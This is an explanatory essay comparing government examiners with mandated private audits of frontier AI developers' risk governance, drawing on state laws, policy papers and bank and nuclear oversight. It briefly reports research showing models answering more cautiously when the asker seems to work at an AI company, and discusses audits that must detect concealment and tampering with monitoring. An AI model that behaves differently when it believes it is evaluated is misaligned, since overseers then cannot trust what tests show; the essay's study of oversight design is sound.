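# State supervision or mandated private audits for frontier AI developers

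## What outside scrutiny of an AI developer's risk governance means

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside scrutiny of their risk governance means that people independent of the company examine how it identifies and limits severe risks, with access to more than it chooses to publish. Lawmakers can arrange this in two basic ways. Under state supervision, government examiners inspect the developer continually, much as bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors do in their industries. Under a mandated private audit, the law requires the developer to commission a review from an independent private body.

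Statutes need a more precise test of who counts as a frontier developer. The three US states with laws on the subject, California, New York and Illinois, define one as a developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and they reserve the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer to define frontier models by capability, as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Capability tracks danger more closely than computing power does, but the number of operations would be easier for a court to establish.

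The risks at issue are catastrophic risks, which California and Illinois define as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from biased hiring tools and bad medical advice, however severe.

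Risk governance consists of the policies, decision procedures, internal controls and responsible people through which a developer handles such risks. The company decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, and at what level. It tests each new model for them, adds safeguards if the model reaches that level, and gives someone the authority to approve or refuse release. Other staff protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and prepare for incidents. The developer sets all this out in a frontier AI framework, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Act requires the framework to also cover models that the company uses only internally.

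Several laws make developers publish these frameworks, but the public has no way to tell whether a company keeps the promises in them. Suppose a framework says that a committee will review all test results before a release. The public sees the release and perhaps a summary of the tests, but it would need internal records or employees' accounts to learn whether the committee met, saw the bad results as well as the good ones, and had enough time to read them. Brundage and colleagues observe that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a negative finding. California and New York both require published frameworks, but the law firm Akerman finds no clear mechanism in either state for verifying that developers follow them. Both states, like Illinois, ban false statements, but the ban helps only if someone can tell that a statement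 is false.

More disclosure would close only part of this gap. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards against weapons questions work would also help people defeat them, so the Illinois law lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Much of the remaining material takes an expert to interpret. The developer is also judging its own work while competitors press it to release quickly, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They argue for private auditing, and several contributors to their paper work for organisations that could do it. The problem they describe would be just as good a reason to use government examiners.

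### Six questions that separate the two designs

How an outside review works depends on who chooses the reviewer, who pays, who sets the scope, what the reviewer may see, who receives the findings and who can act on them. Labels such as "independent" and "third-party" leave most of this unspecified. The table lists the answers for each design in its pure form.

| Question | State supervision | Mandated private audit |
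|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The agency assigns its own staff | The developer picks a firm that meets the legal criteria |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or developers through a compulsory levy | The developer, under a contract |
| Who sets the scope? | The agency, which can widen it as it goes | The statute and the contract |
| What may the reviewer see? | Whatever the law lets the agency demand | Whatever the law or contract obliges the developer to open |
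| Who receives the findings? | The agency and the developer, mostly in confidence | The developer, then often the state and the public in redacted form |
| Who can act on them? | The agency itself | The developer's management and board; the state only if it has separate powers |

An audit is client-paid when the audited company both selects and pays the auditor, who knows that the company can hire someone else next year. The Illinois statute forbids developers to make the fee depend on the audit's results, but it still lets them choose the auditor. State supervision may cost the industry just as much, since a government can fund its examiners through a levy, a compulsory charge on the firms they oversee. But a developer can't withhold that money from an examiner whose conclusions it dislikes.

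The difference in scope matters when a reviewer finds something unexpected. An examiner who is reviewing the security of model weights and learns that the release committee has stopped meeting can spend the next month investigating the committee. An auditor can do so only if the contract covers it. A right to documents can also be worth little without a right to talk to the staff who wrote them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, "These auditors need access to people, primarily."

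Mandated private audits often disclose more to the public than state supervision does. Bank examiners and banks, for example, exchange what American law calls confidential supervisory information. Neither side may freely publish it, which encourages candour but leaves outsiders uninformed. A mandated audit commonly ends in a report that the developer must post on its website, with redactions.

State supervision and mandated private audits differ most in the reviewer's power to act. A private auditor can record a failure, recommend a remedy and refuse to sign a clean report. A state examiner works for a body that can order changes, and a developer that knows this may make them before it is ordered to. This discretion is both the main attraction of state supervision and the main worry about it, because officials can use it badly or not at all. Either kind of reviewer can be captured, meaning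 that it drifts towards serving the interests of those it oversees. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture". Her objection concerned private evaluators, but it also applies to government staff based in the same building, who would form friendships there too.

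Legislators can also combine state supervision with private oversight. One option is an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the developer hires and the government licenses. The government can revoke that license. Another is a self-regulatory organization, which the industry funds and which writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision, as FINRA does for American securities brokers.

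### Following a framework and having a good one

A compliance audit checks whether the developer follows its own framework, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework and its safeguards would be good enough if everyone followed them fully.

A hypothetical company's framework requires staff to put 200 multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses to each model before release. If the model answers fewer than 80 per cent correctly, the company will release it without special safeguards once the head of safety has signed the result. A new model scores 76 per cent, the head of safety signs, and the company releases it. A compliance auditor obtains the test logs, confirms that staff tested the same version they released, checks the score, the signature and the date, and accurately reports that the company complied.

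An adequacy assessor would fail the framework, even though no one at the company broke a rule. Its multiple-choice questions measure recall of facts, but the danger is that a model might coach a novice through weeks of laboratory work. Nobody has explained why the threshold is 80 per cent. The rule also does not cover the months before release, when hundreds of employees used the model without safeguards.

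Compliance audits can also favor companies with weaker frameworks. A developer with a demanding framework that misses one of its own deadlines gets a deviation in its report, while the invented company gets a clean report. When a developer writes its own standard, a compliance audit on its own gives it a reason to make modest, vague commitments. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* therefore says that the Illinois audit, which is a compliance audit, will serve its purpose only if the frameworks are concrete. A government can reduce this problem by setting minimum contents for every framework, so that the auditor checks the company against a standard it did not write alone.

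Adequacy is much harder to judge than compliance, because the assessor needs a standard from outside the company. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that separates the two reviews, supplies one. A licensed IVO would judge whether a developer's precautions are sufficient for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. No laboratory test produces those numbers. Krywko reports that auditors have no agreed standard even for what a rigorous audit involves, and NYU Stern describes safety benchmarks as contested. An adequacy assessment therefore relies on judgement more than a compliance audit does.

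Both state examiners and private firms can check compliance and assess adequacy, but the choice between them matters more for adequacy. Checking compliance requires access, competence and honesty. Finding a framework inadequate also requires telling a company that its own standards are too low, without a rulebook to cite, and the company will ask what authority the reviewer has to make that judgment.

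### Reviewing a company and testing a model

Much of the public discussion of AI oversight is about testing individual models, which is narrower than scrutinizing a developer's risk governance. Testers give a model tasks, such as finding flaws in software or answering questions about pathogens, and check how well it does and whether its safeguards hold. Governments already do some of this testing. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

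A test measures one version of one model under specific conditions. In a governance review, outsiders examine what the company does with the result, including who sees it, who can stop a release because of it, and what happens when it arrives two days before the launch date. A model can pass every test while its weights are stored on a poorly secured server, or while the company already runs a more capable successor internally that no outsider has tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation because risk comes from software, hardware and governance together.

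Test results can also depend on who appears to be running the test. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models identical tasks while varying the apparent identity of the person asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but when the person appeared to work for an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. A tester may therefore see better behaviour than ordinary users get, and may find no sign of this in the model's output. Governance reviewers still need test results to judge how well safeguards work, but they also need to find out how the company ran the tests and which results it set aside.

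### Why the choice became urgent in 2026

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In Congress, a June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), combined IVO audits with a government centre for AI standards, and the FRONTIER Act followed in late July with provisions that would override state audit laws. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which each will work with an "independent external auditor" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December, though no deadline has been set for them to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire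 auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). All of these measures assign auditing to private reviewers. The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, so the terms on which the six companies hire auditors could become the starting point for a federal statute.

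## The case for government examiners

Peter Wills argued for government examiners before any of these measures existed. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), he describes supervision as officials' power to obtain a company's non-public information, combined with wide discretion in acting on it. Wills would grant these powers only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. He concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

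The claim that nothing else would work rests largely on how fast fixed rules go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it spends longer computing a response, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

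Legislators could instead write a general principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", an example from *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). Such a principle won't go out of date, but someone has to decide what it requires of a particular company this month. An examiner who knows the company can make that decision, and can ask for something different next year.

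In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a shorter version of the argument, Wills adds that discretion also lets a government hold back. Since many of the gravest risks are still speculative, officials could start by gathering information and spreading good safety practices among developers, and delay a release only if they found serious danger. Companies would have a reason to be open with officials, since openness could earn them lighter treatment.

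This is a better argument against fixed rules than against private audits, because auditors can also change what they look for if the law lets them. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to apply to large developers rather than to particular models, but they take no position on who should examine those developers. Wills values supervisors' power to give orders, which private auditors lack, because it brings the public interest into release decisions that companies otherwise make alone. But a threshold could still determine which companies the examiners may enter under his scheme, because he would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

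### How bank examiners work

Supervision in this sense grew out of banking. In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) describe how their own institution, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, did this in about 2014. A dedicated team of 8 to 21 people, 12 on average, supervised each of the largest firms, alongside about nine specialists in particular risks. A senior officer dealt with the chief executive and the board, while other members followed the firm's finances, main businesses or internal controls. Each firm remained responsible for managing its risks, and the team's job was to make sure it had strong processes for doing so.

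The team began each year by identifying the bank's main risks and writing a plan, which it did not share with the bank. It received daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports and could request any other document the bank produced. Papers written for senior managers and directors were especially useful, since they showed what the decision-makers knew. In meetings, examiners asked questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often asked several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

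If something worried the examiners, they held extra meetings, requested special data or tested individual transactions. They could also open a formal examination, which meant notifying the bank, setting out their questions in a memo, documenting their findings, presenting them at a meeting and sending a report. Formal examinations were slower, so teams often preferred informal inquiries. Routine monitoring and other everyday work took up about 60 per cent of staff time.

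Examiners then had several ways to make a bank fix the problems they had found. The table shows how often they used each at the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed between January 2011 and November 2014.

| Action | What it means for the bank | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | It must fix a problem within a reasonable time | 1,340 |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | It must start fixing an urgent or repeated problem at once | 160 |
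| Memorandum of understanding or "4(m)" agreement | It agrees to deal with more serious failings, often under restrictions | 20 |
| Other formal action, such as a cease and desist order | It faces fines or limits on its business if it does not comply | 20 |

Most actions in the bottom row are public, and the rest normally stay confidential. Examiners could go straight to a severe measure, but they usually began with a mild one and escalated if the bank did too little. The bank proposed a remedy, and examiners checked that it worked and was likely to last. The matters requiring attention that examiners closed during this period had been open for an average of 1.4 years, and about half of all those issued were still open when the period ended.

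The Fed has since changed its approach. Under its current principles, staff may issue either kind of "matter" on safety grounds only if the problem, left alone, would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) tells staff not to assume that past practices should continue. When the Federal Reserve (2025) announced the first version of the principles, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, described the change as sharpening supervision's focus rather than narrowing it. Anyone proposing bank supervision as a model for AI therefore needs to specify whether they mean the Fed's earlier approach or its current one.

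### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors inside nuclear power plants. The practice began as a trial in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and in 2022 the NRC had about 150, including some at fuel facilities and construction sites. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires plants to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees.

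A guide posted by Japan's nuclear regulator describes an American inspector's morning. The inspector visits the control room to ask operators about the state of the plant, attends the meeting on the day's planned work and reports to the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). During the rest of the day, inspectors read logbooks, watch tests and repairs, walk through the plant and ask workers whether they have safety concerns. They also check that the company has recorded and fixed its problems. Some visits take place at night or on weekends. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices cover subjects such as fire protection and radiation.

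If inspectors find a significant problem, they tell the plant's operators and NRC management, which considers enforcement. Unlike bank examiners, they also publish their assessments, in quarterly reports. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes changes adopted or proposed since 2025 that reduce baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent but keep two resident inspectors at each plant.

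An AI examiner may not need an office at the company, since most of the evidence is electronic. The New York Fed's teams spent roughly 90 per cent of their hours at the banks in the decade before 2014, but only about 55 per cent in 2014. By then they could reach the banks' systems remotely, and the Fed was moving them back to its own offices, partly to make them more independent.

### A year at one AI developer

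The most detailed recent plan for government examination of AI companies is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026. Government staff would examine every covered developer from the outset, and a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's would review each company's safety practices. Private firms might later help to check compliance, but only the government would ever judge whether a framework is adequate.

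Suppose such a team spends a year at the invented company described earlier, which adds special safeguards only if a model scores at least 80 per cent on its virus test. In January the examiners read the framework, the release committee's minutes and the safety staff's memos to management. They decide to spend the year examining the virus test, the security of the model weights and the use of new models inside the company. They also receive the first of the quarterly filings that ARI would require on the automation of AI research. This filing gives the share of computing power that the company devotes to autonomous work and the share of the results that people check.

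In March an examiner compares the logs of the latest virus test with the summary that management saw. The summary lists one run, with a score of 78 per cent, but the logs contain three, including one in which the model scored 83. The head of safety says a technical fault spoiled that run. In a separate interview, the engineer who ran the test remembers no fault.

The team opens a formal examination, repeats the test and finds no fault either. It brings in a biologist, who confirms that the questions test only recall. Access records show that 300 employees have been using the model without safeguards since January. Wills considers the ability to discover such unpublicised uses one of the main benefits of supervision.

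In May the examiners write to the board. They give the company 30 days to restrict internal access, and 60 days to report every test run and add a test of practical laboratory help. If the Fed's record is any guide, most cases would end with a letter like this. But this company does nothing and announces a release date in July.

Under Wills's scheme, supervisors could delay the release, require changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. ARI would limit emergency orders to present or imminent severe harm. A senior official could stop a model's development or use at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence to grant the extension. Evidence that a test was badly designed might not meet that standard. ARI would therefore also have developers write stopping conditions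 into their frameworks, so that if there were a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, the release would pause until the dispute was resolved.

In the autumn, the team checks the company's repairs and works with examiners at other developers to compare how each company decides which test runs to report. The team's conclusions inform the following year's plan.

### Continuous and dedicated attention

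Michael Bennett, in an essay that builds on Wills's work, argues that a government should use these powers for more than an annual visit. He favours "dedicated continuous supervision", in which staff monitor a company throughout the year and concentrate on it for long enough to know it well. Banking and nuclear power have such regimes, and Bennett thinks the reasons for them apply to AI too.

One reason to use government examiners is that they make gaming harder. A company that knows exactly what it must report, and when, can meet the letter of a requirement while defeating its purpose. It is harder to prepare for an examiner who may ask for anything at any time. Bennett is unsure which industries are most prone to gaming, though the money at stake gives AI companies a clear motive. Examiners would still depend on the company to organise material, because no team could read everything.

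Large AI companies are complicated, and even the people who build their technology understand it poorly. Examiners who stay with one company can learn which committee really makes the decisions and whose warnings managers tend to ignore. The New York Fed came to a similar view after the financial crisis. After it reorganised in 2011, the share of its risk specialists who spent most of their time on a single firm rose from less than 5 per cent to more than 30 per cent. Eisenbach and colleagues describe this change but do not assess whether it improved supervision.

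The speed of AI development is a stronger reason. A company can train a model and use it internally for months between two annual audits. Examiners with continuous access could see this in time to affect it, but only if they also acted faster than bank examiners do. If a developer took 1.4 years to correct a fault, it could release several new models in the meantime.

Such close attention is expensive, so Bennett reserves it for industries with few firms, where accidents could do great damage. He counts 54 American nuclear plants, eight bank holding companies under the Fed's fullest supervision and three to six US companies at the AI frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. At the New York Fed's average of about 21 team members and risk specialists per firm, ten developers would need roughly 210 examiners. That is a modest number for a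 national government, though finding people with the right skills would be harder than paying for the posts.

Bennett acknowledges that banking and nuclear power may have intensive supervision partly for political and historical reasons. Both industries have widely agreed measures of risk, which AI lacks. Bennett sees this lack as a further reason for flexible oversight. But it also makes such oversight riskier, since a company would have little basis for appeal if an examiner's judgement were wrong.

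### The drawbacks that advocates concede

Wills accepts that examiners with so much discretion could make arbitrary or biased decisions, obstruct useful products and leave companies unsure how to comply. His summary offers few safeguards beyond careful institutional design and good hiring. ARI's plan sets firmer limits, with statutory criteria for using the powers, prompt court review of emergency orders, and an expiry date nine years after enactment unless Congress renews the law. ARI also says that the Trump administration already regularly blocks frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. If that is right, an examination law could limit the discretion that officials now exercise without clear rules.

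Capture is a more serious problem for supervision than for most other kinds of regulation, as Bennett concedes. Examiners have a lot of latitude, meet company staff constantly and do much of their work in confidence. Some may hope for a better-paid job at the company, and others may simply come to share its outlook. Wills's full article proposes several remedies, which Bennett quotes:

- moving examiners to another company at least every five years
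- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised
- doing more of the work away from the company's offices
- examining one issue across several companies
- dividing supervision among overlapping agencies and having other organisations review the examiners' work
- hiring people with different outlooks and giving someone the job of devil's advocate.

Existing regulators already limit how close examiners get to the firms they oversee. The Fed generally limits a team member to five years at one firm, and its senior officers at the largest New York firms it supervises had stayed for an average of only 2.3 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows inspectors up to seven years at a plant, discourages them from attending social activities with plant employees, and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff. ARI would rotate examination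 teams and restrict moves between government and the companies.

An examiner who rotates out after two years takes away much of the knowledge that justified a dedicated team, and a long waiting period could put off applicants who expect to return to industry. Comparing companies looks more promising, because it can show examiners that a practice they have come to accept is unusually lax, and it lets them keep what they know about each firm. Such comparisons made up about half of the New York Fed teams' work in 2014. However, Sullivan & Cromwell reports that the principles the Fed issued in November 2025 include a presumption against such reviews, so an agency's leaders can weaken this protection without a change in the law.

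Examiners who hold a developer's secrets would also be a target for hackers and spies. Bennett would have them inspect model weights on the company's premises rather than take copies away. This conflicts with Wills's suggestion of moving work off-site to prevent regulatory capture. Bennett would resolve the conflict by letting examiners do most of their work remotely and visit the company when they need direct access to a model.

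Finally, an agency with broad access to AI companies would attract requests to investigate privacy, discrimination and much else, which could distract it from catastrophic risk. Wills would confine its mandate to the most serious risks, and Bennett would make sure that other regulators handled the rest. ARI's plan would list five areas of risk in the statute, including manipulation and influence operations, and would let the regulator add areas but not remove any of those five.

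## The case for private auditors that developers must hire

Advocates of private oversight also want experts to scrutinize AI companies, but they would have licensed private bodies do it. An influential version of the idea appears in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

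Hadfield and Clark begin with two weaknesses in existing AI policy. First, governments struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements. Canadian rules specify how fast a flame may travel across the fabric of a soft toy, but no equivalent measure exists for an AI system that must be "fair" or "robust". Second, lawmakers tend to leave such details to industry standards bodies, where most of the experts work for companies that will adopt the standards. Hadfield and Clark object that this lets people who do not answer to the public make political decisions.

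### How a regulatory market would work

Their solution is for the government to decide what AI companies must achieve while private regulators work out how. The government first sets an outcome, which may be a general principle or a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Firms and non-profits that want a licence to regulate must show that their methods would achieve that outcome. Every company the law covers must then hire a licensed regulator, though it may choose which one and switch later. The regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and may collect fines if the government allows it. The government keeps checking the results and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

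Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming firm, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts would license firms whose testing gave "high confidence" that a model could withstand the best available attempts to get help making such a weapon. The panel would decide what counted as high confidence and refine its criteria as it saw more of the firms' work.

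The example also shows why the scheme is harder to apply to catastrophic risk. A government can compare the regulators responsible for the cars by counting crashes. It hopes that no AI model will ever enable a biological attack, so the panel has no similar count for comparing red-teaming firms. The panel has to judge the firms' methods instead, which takes much the same expertise as judging their clients' models.

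### Preventing a race to the bottom

A company that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark reply that licensed regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they met public goals, since the government would hold all of them to the same outcome. Regulators would also have a reason to expose rivals that cheated. The government might need to cap market shares and make switching easy so that no regulator became complacent, but easy switching would also help companies leave strict regulators.

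All this depends on a government that can recognise poor work and is willing to revoke licences. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to explore how a government might encourage good work. In their model, private regulators decide whether to invest in good tools and staff. AI companies observe that decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely. Investing raises a regulator's costs, so without government intervention no regulator invests.

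A flat government payment does not help if officials cannot tell good regulators from bad ones. A bounty for each unsafe company caught fails because companies behave safely when they face a good regulator, so that regulator catches nobody and earns nothing for its investment. Bova and his co-authors recommend paying every regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. When the risks were uncertain, a market with this incentive balanced safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation did.

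The solution requires public money and a government that does its own monitoring. The model also has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. They also suggest that a government could oversee five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. But there may be as many regulators as frontier developers, in which case the government would have no fewer organizations to oversee.

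### Legal protection in exchange for certification

Dean Ball, the policy researcher who wrote with Ramakrishnan, adapts regulatory markets into a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A commission of officials and outside experts would license several private bodies. Each body would publish safety and security standards and annually audit the developers it certified. In return, those developers would gain protection from some tort claims, which are civil lawsuits seeking compensation for harm. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, the victim could sue the criminal but not the developer.

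The protection would cover only misuse by others, so a developer would still be liable if a model it was using internally escaped and began defrauding people. A developer would also lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball proposes his own safeguard against lax certifiers. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers known for leniency. But the commission might hesitate to expose blameless companies to lawsuits. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

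A developer that refuses a mandated audit breaks the law, whereas one that stays out of Ball's scheme only remains exposed to lawsuits, so its incentive to join is only as strong as its fear of being sued. This choice would show only which system developers prefer, though Ball sees it as a market test of whether private governance works better than ordinary liability. The people who might lose their right to sue would have no say in the choice.

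Ball also offers weaker versions, such as limiting full protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Brundage and many co-authors, including Ball, warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. The advocacy group Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, likewise presented IVOs as part of a voluntary system in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. Fathom has since welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which would make them compulsory for the largest developers.

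### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues describe in much more detail what private auditors would do inside a frontier developer. They argue for reviewing the whole organisation because an accurate finding about one part can be misleading. An auditor might approve the main product while a business partner uses a riskier preview version. The company might later connect an approved model to a new tool or relax one of its filters. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a single chat may still help with them as part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions.

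Auditors would therefore examine more than the models. Records of how the company used its chips, for example, could reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. Interviews might show that staff routinely cut corners despite the written policies.

Auditors' conclusions would also need to expire. Auditors might review slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, investigate major events such as releases when they happened, and use automated monitoring for frequent changes to products. Each certificate would list the conditions it depended on, and the auditor would downgrade it if those conditions no longer held.

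### Four levels of assurance

A brief audit and a deep one can both end in a favourable report, so readers need to know how much confidence each deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The costs in the table are their rough and very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
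|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests found no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between policy and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
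| AAL-3, high | Several years | The company has conducted no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The company in the earlier example told its managers about a virus test score of 78 but not about another run that scored 83. At AAL-1, auditors would run their own tests and might discover the dangerous ability that way, but they would largely trust the company's account of its internal procedures. At AAL-2, they would also read samples of the test logs and interview staff, so they could find the missing run if their sample included it. AAL-3 auditors would have continuous access to the company's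 records and could follow the release decision as managers made it. At AAL-4, tamper-evident records would also help auditors detect an attempt to delete the run from the logs.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They counted among the first examples a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. They thought AAL-2 could become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant early investment. One obstacle is proving that the auditor has seen everything, since an employee could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

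The higher levels also depart from the usual model of a private audit. At AAL-3, auditors would stay for years, examine anything that concerned them and be paid by someone other than the developer. For AAL-4, the authors think government involvement is probably necessary. An audit paid for by the developer could therefore reach only AAL-2, where auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Stronger assurance would require someone else to pay, even if the auditors remained private.

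### Expertise and speed

Brundage and colleagues accept that governments could do at least some of this work, but they favour having private auditors do most of it, partly because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the pace of AI development. Governments would oversee the auditors by setting minimum standards for their competence and independence, accrediting or supervising them, and penalising negligent or misleading audits.

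Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar argument for a "free market of verifiers and auditors". In his 2026 defence of the FRONTIER Act, he predicts that this market would attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. Hadfield and Clark go further and argue that even if governments recruited top engineers, those engineers would lack the incentives and support to invent new tools for overseeing AI.

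But the private sector does not yet have many experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff, while Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reports more than 100 technical staff. Ball agrees that the British and American institutes have hired capable people, and does not count recruitment among the problems unique to government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier AI at scale. A guaranteed market might attract more experts, but the government would still need its own specialists to judge the auditors. King himself wants Congress to invest heavily in the government's testing centre.

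One argument for private bodies is that they can change their methods quickly, without waiting for a new law. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work. But examiners with the discretion that Wills describes could change their methods too. Private bodies may adopt new technology faster than government agencies, which Ball says tend to be slow to do so. This could become important if, as he expects, overseers come to rely on AI agents to monitor other AI systems.

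Finding a problem quickly helps less when the auditor can't order the developer to fix it. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators might have that power, since a government could authorise them to impose requirements. Without it, the speed of the response depends on the developer or the government.

### Competition between methods

Nobody yet knows how best to assess a frontier developer, which is a good reason to try several approaches. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators checking whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results and one asks panels of people to judge test cases. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company can enter several countries by hiring one regulator that they all accept. Government examiners could not easily serve several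 countries in this way, because each agency works for its own state.

But competition improves only what customers reward, and the customers here are the developers. King argues that auditors would need a good track record to win business, since no developer wants an auditor that is slow, incompetent or more expensive. A developer would have little reason, though, to avoid one that was quick, cheap and undemanding. Competition therefore cannot guarantee rigour on its own, and King relies on the threat of losing a licence to prevent biased or shoddy work.

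Some developers might pay for a strict auditor anyway. Brundage and colleagues expect a credible audit to help a company win corporate and government customers, and perhaps get better insurance terms. That incentive is weaker for catastrophic risk, because many of the potential victims are not customers. It is weaker still for a developer that sells nothing. The market would also be so small that an auditor could hardly afford to lose a client. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened once one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that frontier AI auditors would struggle to stay below that level.

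AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers pick their auditors creates a conflict of interest. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the harm, whereas an auditor might lose only its reputation. Brundage and colleagues also think insurers have strong reasons to measure risk accurately, but they doubt that insurance suits the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

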